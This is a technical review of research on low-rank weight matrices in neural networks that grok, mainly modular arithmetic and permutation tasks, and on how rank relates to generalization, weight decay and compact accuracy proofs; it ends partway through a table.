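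For the standard transformer, the by-product view fits the evidence best, and Mehendale and Chopra also call compression a signature of grokking rather than its cause. But they tested only half of that view, since none of their experiments kept the transformer's rank high to see whether it would still generalize. Raising the effective rank of W_in would not be enough, because an experimenter could do that by strengthening directions that its inputs hardly use, which would barely change the outputs. An informative experiment would have to preserve directions that the outputs depend on, which would mean preserving the memorized solution itself.

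## Why do some studies find full-rank weights?

The experiments on what causes low rank all start from the finding that a transformer trained on modular addition ends up with low-rank weight matrices. Yongzhong Xu reports the opposite for transformers trained on three modular tasks at once. The most likely reason is that Xu truncated the change in each matrix since the start of training, rather than the matrix itself. Weight decay has erased the random starting matrix by the end of training, so the change includes the negative of that full-rank matrix. Xu's published settings support this explanation, but it still needs a direct test.

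### Two ways to rebuild a network

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained transformers to compute a + b, ab and a² + b² modulo 97, with half of the pairs as training data. The three tasks shared an embedding and a trunk of two or four layers, and each had its own output matrix, or head. Xu used three network sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, and five decay settings. All 15 combinations generalized.

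Xu then rebuilt each trained network from its starting weights plus a simplified version of what training had changed. The first method works on one matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the starting matrix from the final one.
2. Keep only the 64 strongest directions of the difference.
3. Add the starting matrix back.

Xu did this to every trunk matrix at once and left the embedding and heads as trained. The second method uses the whole path of training:

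1. Save all the weights at intervals, and write each saved network as one long list of numbers.
2. Subtract the starting list from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a table.
3. Apply the SVD to this table. Its strongest directions, called principal components, are the directions in which the network moved furthest during training.
4. Keep only the part of the final change that lies along the first few components, and add it to the starting weights.

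With five components, the rebuilt networks had a test accuracy of 93.5% to 99.4%, averaged over the three tasks. Truncating the matrices gave much worse results, especially with strong weight decay:

| Decay setting | 2 layers, width 128 | 4 layers, width 128 | 4 layers, width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 29% | 19% |
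| 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8% |

Xu concludes that the learned algorithm is "holographic". On this view, training follows a simple path but spreads the algorithm over all the matrices at full rank, and weak directions matter because their effects combine across matrices.

The two results are compatible because each principal component is a complete set of trunk matrices, and those matrices can all have full rank. Storing five components therefore takes five times as many numbers as storing the trunk. Xu acknowledges that the components come from saved checkpoints and lists finding them from the final weights alone as an open problem.

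Xu also flattened each matrix's change into a row, stacked the rows into a table and truncated it. With half of the components kept, accuracy was between 1% and 11%. This is weak evidence for a holographic code, because entries in the same position of different matrices have no particular relation to each other. The rows are probably nearly orthogonal, in which case dropping half of the components is much like resetting half of the matrices to their random starting values.

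### The starting matrix inside the change

With a learning rate of η and a decay setting of λ, a fraction of about e^(−ηλT) of the starting weights remains after T steps. Xu gives a learning rate of 0.001 and the approximate number of steps that some of the networks took to generalize, which is enough for a calculation:

| Network | Decay setting | Steps | Starting weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
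| Smallest | 0.1 | 157,000 | e^−15.7, or 0.000015% |
| Smallest | 1.0 | 25,000 | e^−25, or 0.0000000014% |
| Largest | 1.0 | 6,400 | e^−6.4, or 0.17% |

The final matrix is therefore almost exactly L, the part that the network learned, and the change is L − W₀. If we keep every direction of the change, adding W₀ back cancels it. If we keep only 64, the cancellation is incomplete:

W₀ + (64 strongest directions of L − W₀) = L − (remaining directions of L − W₀)

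Suppose training had shrunk one 128-by-128 matrix to all zeros, which has rank 0. The change from its initial value W₀ would be −W₀, which has rank 128. Truncating the change to its 64 strongest directions and adding W₀ back would give the weaker half of a random matrix instead of zeros. If L had rank 13, the change would have a rank of at least 115. Xu's procedure would report nearly full rank in both cases.

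The leftover is substantial. The weaker half of the directions holds about 11% of the sum of squares in a random 128-by-128 matrix, and about 21% in a random 256-by-128 matrix, the shape of the MLP matrices here. Every matrix in the rebuilt trunk therefore contains a random disturbance roughly a third to a half as large as the starting weights.

Xu's measurements of the change in the weights look much like those of a random matrix. On average, it took 44% to 52% of the directions to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, and 77% to 80% to account for 99%. For an untrained square matrix, the known distribution of singular values gives 51% and 77%. Averaging in the MLP matrices raises these to about 56% and 82%, so the measured changes are only slightly more concentrated than noise. We would expect this if L is low-rank and fairly small compared with W₀, but also if L is spread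 over many directions, and we can't distinguish these cases from the spectrum of the difference.

This calculation uses published settings but is not itself a published refutation. It assumes that weight decay applied to every trunk matrix, as it does by default in AdamW. It shows that Xu's test can't establish full rank, but it doesn't show that these networks have low-rank weights.

Two of Xu's results also suggest that a random leftover doesn't always ruin accuracy. When Xu truncated only the heads to rank 64, accuracy stayed above 99%, although the same argument implies that about 6% of the squared size of their starting matrices lay outside the 64 directions kept. The heads act only once, at the end, whereas disturbances in the trunk pass through up to four layers and can build up. The widest network's result is harder to explain, because accuracy was still 70% to 75% at the three weakest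 decay settings even though keeping 64 of its 256 directions leaves out about 38% of the squared size of a square starting matrix.

The same problem affects another test of how fragile the solution is. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, multiplied the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05 and added it to the starting weights. Accuracy fell to about 1%, which Xu took to mean that the solution sits at an extremely precise point. But multiplying the change by 0.95 gives

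W₀ + 0.95(W_final − W₀) = 0.95 W_final + 0.05 W₀

so the test also mixes 5% of the random starting weights into the network. If decay has made the trained weights much smaller than the starting ones, this could do far more damage than the rescaling. Multiplying the final weights themselves by 0.95 would separate the two effects. Xu's pruning test has a similar flaw, because it resets the weights that changed least to their random starting values instead of to zero.

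### Why stronger decay looks less compressible

At rank 64, the smallest network's accuracy falls from 67% at a decay setting of 0.1 to 3.5% at 1.0. The calculation shows that even the weakest setting erased practically all of the starting matrix, because those runs took so much longer. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be explained by stronger decay erasing more of that matrix.

The size of the learned weights, L, is a better candidate. Decay shrinks L, but the leftover from W₀ is about equally large at every decay setting. Under AdamW, a weight that gets a steady update levels off at a size proportional to 1/λ, and one that gets random updates levels off at a size proportional to 1/√λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 would therefore make L three to ten times smaller, and the leftover three to ten times larger relative to L.

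Xu explains the trend differently. The entropy of the singular values of the change was about 0.87 at every decay setting (1 would mean that all are equal), so Xu infers that decay moves the important information into the weak directions without changing the shape of the spectrum. A spectrum dominated by W₀ would also look the same at every setting. But if L is several times larger under weak decay, it should show up more clearly in the change and make the spectrum more concentrated. This happens in the largest network, where the share of directions needed for 90% of the sum of squares drops from 50% at a decay setting of 1.0 to 44% at 0.1, but the share barely changes in the two smaller networks. The size of the learned weights is therefore at best a partial explanation, and Xu doesn't report the sizes needed to test it.

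### Does training follow a low-dimensional path?

Weight decay also affects the training path, because erasing the starting weights moves the network in a straight line from W₀ towards zero. At a decay setting of 1.0, this movement is nearly complete after 4,000 steps, so most of the networks saved during a 25,000-step run include almost all of it.

This move has full rank in every matrix, but it is only one direction on the path, so a single principal component can remove the starting weights from all the matrices at once. Truncating each matrix to 64 directions can't do this, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two methods.

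It may also explain why the first component is so large. In one of the three-task runs in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, at a decay setting of 1.0, the components gave:

| Components kept | Share of squared distance from the start | Addition | Multiplication | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% | 99.9% | 99% |

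Xu interprets the first component as the path towards memorization, but erasing the starting weights could produce the same share of the squared distance. If the learned weights were at right angles to the starting weights and 0.3 times as long, the erasure direction would hold 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 92%, of that distance. The component can't be pure erasure, because that would leave accuracy near the 1% expected from guessing. Xu didn't subtract the average before computing the components, so the first one probably also includes learned structure that many of the saved networks share. Removing any one of the first three components hurts performance on all three tasks. For the first component, this is unsurprising if removing it puts random weights back into the whole trunk.

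However, erasure can't be the whole explanation. Without weight decay there is nothing to erase. Yet when Xu applied the method to the attention matrices of three-task networks, the first component was larger without decay (70% to 80%) than with it (50% to 55%).

A path can also look low-dimensional without any learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes a long series of independent random steps in a space with many dimensions. They proved that component number k holds a share of

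6/(π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Five components hold 89%, although the steps themselves point in a new direction every time. The reason is that each position includes all the earlier steps, so positions close together in time are similar, and a few slow waves describe most of the movement. If the steps also have a constant drift, the first component simply picks out the drift. When they looked at a large image classifier in training, they found that its components resembled those of a random walk with drift.

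Some of the evidence for low-dimensional training is less impressive when compared with a random walk. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) trained transformers without MLP layers to add marked numbers in a sequence. Three or four components held 90% of the variance in an attention matrix's path during training, but a random walk would need only six. Adding MLP layers removed the clear collapse to a few dimensions.

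Xu's later paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), covers one task at a time and compares the results with simulated random walks. The first component of the attention weights held 68% to 83% of the variance, at least five standard deviations more than in the random walks, so the weights weren't just moving at random. But a random walk without drift is the wrong comparison for training with weight decay, because erasure is a form of drift and would raise the first component's share by itself.

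Xu's accuracy results are stronger evidence than these shares, since a random walk would not produce a network that can multiply. But they don't measure how many directions the algorithm uses. The final change in the weights is a single direction in the space of all weights, so a component pointing exactly along it would recover 100% of the accuracy, however complicated the matrices were. Xu found that this direction lies close to the few directions along which training moved the weights furthest.

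How far a network's weights move in a direction is also a poor guide to how much that direction matters. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) does support a link, finding that the leading directions of the weight updates change the network's outputs along a single Fourier frequency for addition and for multiplication. But in a transformer trained on four tasks, *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) reports that the leading directions of the combined updates were no better than random ones at moving the learned features, while directions taken from each task's own gradient were 20 to 45 times better. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), which studied two language-like tasks, found that the main source of the leading direction switches from the gradient to weight decay when the network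 generalizes.

### Differences that remain

Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final weights and found that keeping 8 to 13 directions was enough for most matrices. If Xu had also truncated the final weights, the counts might still have been higher, because the two studies differ in several other ways.

The most obvious difference is the number of tasks. Xu found that the three tasks use nearly separate directions inside the trunk, so the numbers of directions they need probably add up. If each task needed as many as addition does in the simpler transformer, W_in would need about 3 × 13 = 39 directions. This is well below 64, so the number of tasks alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. The estimate is least reliable for a² + b², because Xu found no simple set of waves that describes it.

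Xu also truncated all the trunk matrices at the same time, so small errors could build up even if each matrix had low rank.

The timing of the measurement may matter more. Xu trained networks with LayerNorm and stopped once all three tasks had passed 95% test accuracy. In Truong's experiments with LayerNorm, only a quarter of the embedding's compression had happened by the time the network generalized. Xu may therefore have measured matrices whose rank really was fairly high, but would have fallen with more training.

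Truong suggests another way to reconcile the findings. A low effective rank means only that a few singular values are much larger than the rest, and the small ones can still be essential. This is correct, and it removes any conflict between Xu's results and studies that report only effective rank. It doesn't reconcile Xu's results with Mehendale and Chopra's, because they deleted the small directions and the outputs stayed within 10%. It also assumes that Xu found small but essential directions in the trained weights, when Xu truncated only the change in the weights.

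### An experiment that would decide

The simplest test is to directly truncate all the final trunk matrices of Xu's networks at once and compare the result with Xu's method at the same rank. Direct truncation to 64 directions should preserve most of the accuracy if the starting matrix causes the failure, but should fail too if the algorithm needs full-rank matrices.

A control could test whether the starting weights, W₀, have any special role. It would replace W₀ with a new random matrix R from the same distribution, truncate W_final − R to 64 directions, and add R back. The final weights contain nothing of R, which was not used in training, and after 25,000 steps at a decay setting of 1.0 they contain almost nothing of W₀ either. If accuracy again drops to a few percent, the failure comes from subtracting a random matrix and is not evidence about how the network stores its algorithm.

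Experiments should also train the same networks for tens of thousands of steps beyond the onset and truncate their weights directly at several points. If 64 directions are too few at the onset but enough later, Xu's networks were full-rank only because training stopped early. When analyzing the training path, it would help to subtract (1 − ηλ)^t W₀ from the weights at step t, instead of W₀. This removes the straight-line decay of the initial weights and leaves only the learned part, so the number of remaining components would be a fairer measure of how simple the learning was.

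## Does it happen on other tasks and in larger networks?

Rank also falls on other tasks and in much larger networks, but only part of the modular-addition finding carries over. Networks trained on other exact rules also learn low-rank weights, and a known algorithm can predict how many directions a network will use. Effective rank also declines in networks trained on images, speech and text, usually more strongly with weight decay. In most of these networks the decline is gradual, and the remaining directions have not yet been matched to any known algorithm.

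### Composing permutations

In another task, a network is given two shuffles, or permutations, of five objects and has to find the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and the order in which two are applied can change the result. For example, swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so the method for modular addition, which uses these rotations, can't work here.

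Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks use matrices instead of angles. Each permutation g gets a matrix ρ(g), and the matrices obey ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies the two matrices to get ρ(ab).
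3. The output weights score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the correct answer.

A d-by-d matrix has d² entries, and the weights have to supply each entry for every permutation. One representation therefore takes up to d² directions in the embedding and as many in the output weights, or fewer if some entries repeat. Modular addition needs two directions per frequency because the four entries of a rotation matrix are a cosine and a sine, each appearing twice, with one sine negated. The symmetries of a regular polygon include reflections as well as rotations, so a 2-by-2 representation of them needs all four directions.

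*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes the seven basic representations for permutations of five objects. The last column of the table shows how often Chughtai and colleagues found each one in 50 MLPs with different random seeds.

| Representation | Matrix size | Directions | Found in the MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (always 1) | 1 × 1 | 1 | – |
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | Most often |
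| Standard | 4 × 4 | 16 | Most often |
| Standard times sign | 4 × 4 | 16 | Less often |
| Two larger ones | 5 × 5 | 25 each | Less often |
| The largest | 6 × 6 | 36 | Never |

The directions add up to 120, the full rank of the embedding. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used only the sign and standard representations, and its embeddings had rank 17, as the algorithm predicts. The same 17 directions accounted for 94% of the variance of the output weights. Projecting the hidden layer onto those directions lowered the loss by 12%, while keeping only the remainder raised it to 4.80, about the loss from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

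Two representations are plenty because together they give the correct answer a clear lead. In the standard representation, an answer's score is the trace of a matrix, which equals the number of objects that stay in place minus 1. All five stay in place for the correct answer, so it scores 4. The best wrong answer differs by one swap and scores 2. The sign representation gives 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. When it is added with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer still scores 2, so one extra direction raises the lead from 2 to 3. In modular addition, by contrast, a single frequency gives such a small lead that the network needs several.

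Rank on this task also depends on the random seed. A network that learned the sign representation and one of the 5-by-5 ones would need 26 directions instead of 17 and could be just as accurate. Chughtai and colleagues confirmed the algorithm on seven groups (sets of operations that combine like permutations or rotations), with four seeds each. In both MLPs and transformers, the representations each network learned explained at least 93% of the variance of the input and output weights. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

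A network can also learn its representations at very different times. In the main network, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. Another run generalized in two jumps as it learned different representations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiments on permutations of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks use cosets, which are families of permutations such as all those that move the first object to third place. Rank can't settle this disagreement because, for five objects, the 25 families of this kind (one for each object and place) span the same 16 directions as the standard representation, apart from a constant.

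Furuta and colleagues found no clear Fourier pattern for the harder modular polynomials, those that don't factorize, so there is no prediction to test for these rules.

### Parity and matrix completion

A parity task asks whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. In principle, the embedding needs only one direction to represent the count of 1s, since later layers can separate odd from even. Truong trained networks on parity with ordinary weight decay and found that the embedding's effective rank fell from 23 at the onset to 3 at the end of training. On multiplication modulo 59, it fell from 35 to 18, much as it did on addition. The final value for parity is close to the theoretical minimum, but without a truncation test we can't tell how many directions the outputs depend on.

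In matrix completion, where the learner fills in the hidden entries of a matrix, low rank is part of the problem itself. Theory predicts that rank can fall in sudden jumps here. Take a product of three matrices with weight decay of strength λ, and suppose that the layers start out balanced. A singular value σ of the product then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = 3σ(σ^(1/3) s − λ)

where s again measures how quickly the loss would fall if σ increased. If s is 1 and λ is 0.1, the direction grows when σ is above 0.001 and shrinks towards zero when it is below. With only two matrices there is no such threshold, because the direction grows whenever s exceeds λ, whatever its size.

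Noise from small training batches can push a weak direction below the threshold, but it can't easily push it back above, because the gradient shrinks along with σ. Wang and Jacot showed in 2023 that training with this noise produces one-way jumps from high to low rank in deep linear networks with weight decay.

Transformers can change suddenly on this task too. In 2024, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu trained one to complete low-rank matrices. Its loss plateaued, then dropped sharply as the network switched from copying the visible entries to predicting the hidden ones. But low rank here is a property of the data, so the drop in loss isn't evidence that the network's own weights lost rank.

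### Images, speech and text

Yunis and colleagues measured the weight matrices of four practical networks, whose hyperparameters came mostly from earlier work. They also trained each network with several strengths of weight decay.

| Network | Task | Decay settings compared |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | Classifying small photographs | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| UNet | Generating handwritten digits | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
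| LSTM, a recurrent network | Recognizing speech | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| 12-layer transformer | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |

Effective rank declined during training in nearly all the matrices, but less obviously than in grokking, and there was no sudden transition from memorization to generalization. The sharpest changes occurred in VGG-16 when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value.

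At least part of the decline comes from strong directions outgrowing weak ones, as in the late phase of the attention-free MLP, so the weak directions may still be there.

In 2026, Yunis extended the measurements to Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. Models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed similar rank trends. In the one MLP layer that Yunis compared across sizes, a smaller share of the singular values grew large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't fade with size, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by 2026 standards.

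Stronger weight decay lowered the rank further in all four of the original networks, and strong enough decay collapsed the weights towards zero. Moderate decay could give better performance than no decay, and some networks trained with heavy decay still generalized at much lower rank. Yunis sees a rough tendency for lower-rank networks to generalize better, until the network loses too much capacity. But weight decay changes more than rank, and these experiments didn't vary rank by itself.

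The effect of weight decay on rank varies between settings. Truong's MLPs, trained on modular arithmetic with ordinary weight decay, ended with a higher embedding rank when decay was stronger.

The speed of weight decay may partly explain the difference in suddenness. The text transformer had a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay setting of 0.1, so decay shrank its weights by at most 0.006% per step. Weights along a direction that gets no gradient would take at least 11,600 steps to halve, compared with 693 in the standard modular-addition transformer. Even if such a network suddenly stopped using a direction, the weights along it would shrink only slowly.

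Rank can fall suddenly even when the task has no exact rule. Yunis trained a 12-layer MLP on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with an initialization scale of 8, a known way to delay generalization. The network memorized the images first and generalized much later, and its rank fell suddenly when it generalized. Whether the fall is sudden therefore seems to depend more on whether training separates memorization from generalization than on the type of task. Pretraining often uses each piece of text only once, so language models have little opportunity to memorize text long before they generalize.

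### Random labels

Networks that fit their training data without learning anything general tend to have higher-rank weights. The comparison between true and random labels was first made with an MLP that classifies photographs. Yunis repeated it on VGG-16 and the speech LSTM, and the middle layers again had lower effective rank with true labels than with random ones.

The gap in the VGG-16 runs probably arises because images of the same class share features, so a few directions can serve many images at once. With random labels, the network has to fit each image separately, much like a transformer that memorizes sums before it learns the rule. Weight decay can't explain the gap by removing unused directions, because these runs didn't use it.

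Yunis kept the learning rate constant to rule out effects of the training schedule, but did not control for how far the weights moved from their starting values. The weights probably move further with random labels, because those are harder to fit. The LSTM comparison is even weaker, because that network never fully memorized its random labels, so its higher rank may partly reflect unfinished training.

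Neighbouring layers also aligned more closely in networks trained on true labels than in those trained on random labels, meaning that the strongest output directions of one layer better matched the strongest input directions of the next. With random labels, this alignment appeared early in training and then faded. The alignment was weaker in VGG-16 than in the MLP.

### Low-rank attention in language models

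Weight decay should lower the rank of a language model most directly in its attention layers, because attention multiplies matrices in pairs (query with key, value with output) and decay on a pair acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* reports that decay significantly lowered the rank of both products in language models and image transformers, even when every training example was new, so the effect does not require repeated data. The released weights of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, also show signs of the effect.

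The same paper reports that the lower rank can damage a language model's performance, and that giving the attention layers their own decay setting had advantages. It also cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which truncating attention matrices after training hurt performance, although their main finding was that truncating selected layers can improve reasoning. Matrix completion is designed to have a low-rank answer, but the attention pattern that predicts text best need not be low-rank.

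Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a more complicated trade-off. They trained language models with different weight decay settings (the usual one is 0.1), then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems.

The table shows which of the settings they tried gave the lowest loss after pretraining and which gave the best average result after fine-tuning.

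| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest pretraining loss did not do best after fine-tuning. In the last row, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the model worse at predicting text but better at the reasoning problems it later trained on, so the stronger decay would look harmful if only pretraining loss were measured.

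Lower rank may have little to do with this benefit. Han and colleagues found that stronger decay also made the model's internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier and reduced overfitting to the training text, and either effect could help fine-tuning. An experiment to isolate the effect of rank would have to cap the rank of the attention products directly, keep weight decay at its usual setting, and include a factorized full-rank control like those in the small-network studies.

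### Connecting the directions to a circuit

In the permutation network, the 16 directions of the standard representation are the entries of a 4-by-4 matrix. When Chughtai and colleagues removed those entries from the hidden layer's activity, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. Researchers have no comparable account of the directions in a language model. No known algorithm predicts how many directions a layer should need, so researchers can't use a measured rank to test an algorithm.

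The truncation tests in the practical networks were also much milder than those in modular addition, because they kept half of the directions. But Yunis found that the truncated networks came closer to the full ones when weight decay was stronger, as expected if stronger weight decay makes the weaker half of the directions matter less.

Some tasks may need more than a small set of directions. Yunis suggests that a language model could require high rank because it has to memorize facts about rare words, while sorting photographs into ten classes might not. Yunis also proposes using strong weight decay to leave only a few directions per matrix, so that researchers might be able to work out what each one does. Too much decay would damage the model, and the language-model results suggest that the limit depends on how long the model trains and what it has to do afterwards.

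## Can rank predict or verify what a network has learned?

No measure computed from the weights alone has yet reliably predicted that a network is about to generalize, or detected that it has stopped generalizing. Low rank is more useful for verification, because it can help guarantee a network's accuracy over all possible inputs with a short calculation, although the guaranteed accuracy is usually far below the true accuracy. Rank also measures only how many directions matter, so finding out what they compute requires further analysis.

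### Warnings before generalization

Predicting generalization from a network's weights would require no test data, but rank changes too late to be useful for this. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks, the drop in rank that accompanies generalization began only once test accuracy was rising in the transformer, and thousands of steps after the onset of generalization in the attention-free MLP. The entropy of a network's representations is not a reliable predictor either, because it can also collapse in a network that never generalizes.

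Mehendale and Chopra tested a more promising candidate, the Fourier inverse participation ratio (IPR). It measures how close the weights of each hidden unit are to a single wave. For each unit, they took the Fourier transform of its weights on the number a, scaled the magnitudes w(f) so that their squares add up to 1, and computed

IPR = average over units of Σ w(f)⁴

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, with frequencies in place of singular values. A pure wave of frequency k appears equally at k and p − k, so its squared magnitudes are each 1/2 and its IPR is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. A unit that spreads its weights evenly over four frequencies has an IPR of 1/8, and random weights give 0.02 to 0.03. Doshi and colleagues showed in 2024 that IPR rises during grokking.

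Mehendale and Chopra used the IPR as an alarm by recording it over an initial window of training and waiting for it to exceed the window's average by three standard deviations. For the transformer, they computed the IPR on the embedding. They also ran the test on five MLPs trained on random labels and on the seven transformers that only memorized. The table gives results for a window of 5,000 steps and also covers spectral IPR, a version based on singular values, and the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient.

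| Measure | Network | Alarm before the onset | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier IPR of W_1 | MLP | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Gradient norm | MLP | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Fourier IPR of W_E | Transformer | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Spectral IPR of W_in | Transformer | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |

The Fourier IPR gave an alarm in every network, whether or not it later generalized. Its lead times also mean little, because in the MLP the alarm nearly always came as soon as the window ended. Windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps therefore gave leads of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. Almost any steady drift would produce a similar alarm. A quantity that rises linearly from the start, for whatever reason, crosses a three-standard-deviation threshold after 1.37 window lengths.

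The false alarms in the transformer count less against rank as a predictor than those in the MLP. The seven transformers trained for only 25,000 steps, and those with a decay setting of 0.3 had risen to a test accuracy of 9% to 13%. Some might have generalized with more training, in which case their alarms would have been very early rather than false. The MLPs trained on random labels had no rule to learn, so their alarms were definitely false.

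Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the MLP, and only the gradient-norm combination in the table caught every onset without a false alarm. They call this result exploratory. With a window of 2,500 steps, the gradient norm gave false alarms in all five random-label networks, and with 10,000 steps, it missed 12 of the 15 onsets. Computing the gradient also requires the training data, so the weights alone aren't enough to use this measure.

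A fairer test of the Fourier IPR would use a fixed threshold instead of a drift from the baseline. Researchers could choose the threshold on one set of networks and test it on new ones, with random-label controls in both sets.

### Signs of a late loss of generalization

A network that has generalized can get worse if training continues long enough. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and fell to around 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The test accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 also fell, from 97% to 68% on average. Their abstract describes a collapse to chance, but guessing on this task would give less than 1%. They give no separate step count for the transformer,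 so it is unclear how far beyond a normal run its decline occurs.

Prakash and Martin looked for signs of the decline by examining the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N, one of the matrix's dimensions. In trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ often falls off roughly as λ^(−α). A small exponent α means a heavy tail, with a few directions much stronger than the rest. According to the theory they use, α is near 2 in the best-trained layers, above 5 or 6 in nearly random ones, and below 2 in overfitted ones.

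Their main signal is the "correlation trap". They shuffle all the entries of a matrix and compare its eigenvalues with those of a purely random matrix whose entries have the same variance. Random-matrix theory gives a sharp upper edge for the random matrix's eigenvalues, and a trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix far above that edge. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the entries, so a trap must come from their values. In a 200-by-200 matrix, one entry 29 times the standard deviation is enough to produce a trap. In a 128-by-512 matrix, an average about a tenth of a standard deviation away from zero is also enough.

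The transformer's averages over its eight matrices were:

| Stage | Test accuracy | α | Traps per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 40% | 4.1 | 0 |
| Generalized | 97% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late in training | 68% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The exponent α is an unreliable warning sign. It can't by itself distinguish a transformer that hasn't yet generalized from one whose performance has declined, because its value is about the same in both stages. In the digit network, α moves the other way, falling from 2.9 at the peak to 1.1 in the decline. Values below 2 are supposed to indicate overfitting, but four of the transformer's eight matrices had exponents below 2 when test accuracy was at its best. Prakash and Martin also found many layers below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but they didn't show that those layers are harmful.

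Traps are a better indicator. None appeared in either network until the decline, and then all eight matrices of the transformer had at least three. But a digit network with weight decay, the closest thing to a negative control, also developed traps (two in the first layer and one in the second), although its accuracy dropped only slightly. Stopping training at the first trap might therefore stop a network that was still close to its best. The study can't give a false-alarm rate because it has no group of networks that trained for equally long and kept generalizing. It also doesn't measure how far in advance traps appear, but one checkpoint just before the digit network's collapse already had a trap, so some warning may be possible.

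The transformer's Fourier spectrum gives a better idea of what goes wrong. At a checkpoint with perfect test accuracy, three frequencies held 89% of the embedding's Fourier power. At a later checkpoint with 60% accuracy, the same three were still the strongest but held only 12%. Averaged over all inputs, the later network's outputs still favoured the correct answer and used mainly those frequencies. The Fourier circuit therefore seems to have survived with a lot of interference, although Prakash and Martin call the decline catastrophic forgetting.

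### Proving accuracy with low-rank attention

Low rank could be more useful for proving that a network works. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which is possible for 9,409 sums but not for most tasks. A compact proof uses knowledge of the network's structure to guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less computation. If a circuit uses only a few directions, the proof can combine their exact effect with a worst-case bound on the rest.

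Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number (the query) and a column for each number it might attend to. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is 13, so the table is almost exactly rank one.

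For example, suppose the rank-one part gives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 1.2 and 2.4 in every row, and the rest of the table is an error matrix E. Two entries in a row of E differ by at most √2 times its largest singular value, because their difference comes from multiplying E by a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1, which has length √2. If the largest singular value is 0.5, the error can change a difference in scores by at most 0.71. That is less than 1.2, so the larger number always gets more attention, and we don't have to check each row. If the largest singular value is 1, the limit rises to 1.41. The proof still works for 1 and 3 but fails for neighbouring numbers, even if the network handles them perfectly.

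The table gives average results for several of the proofs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Analyze attention, copying and the skip connection separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
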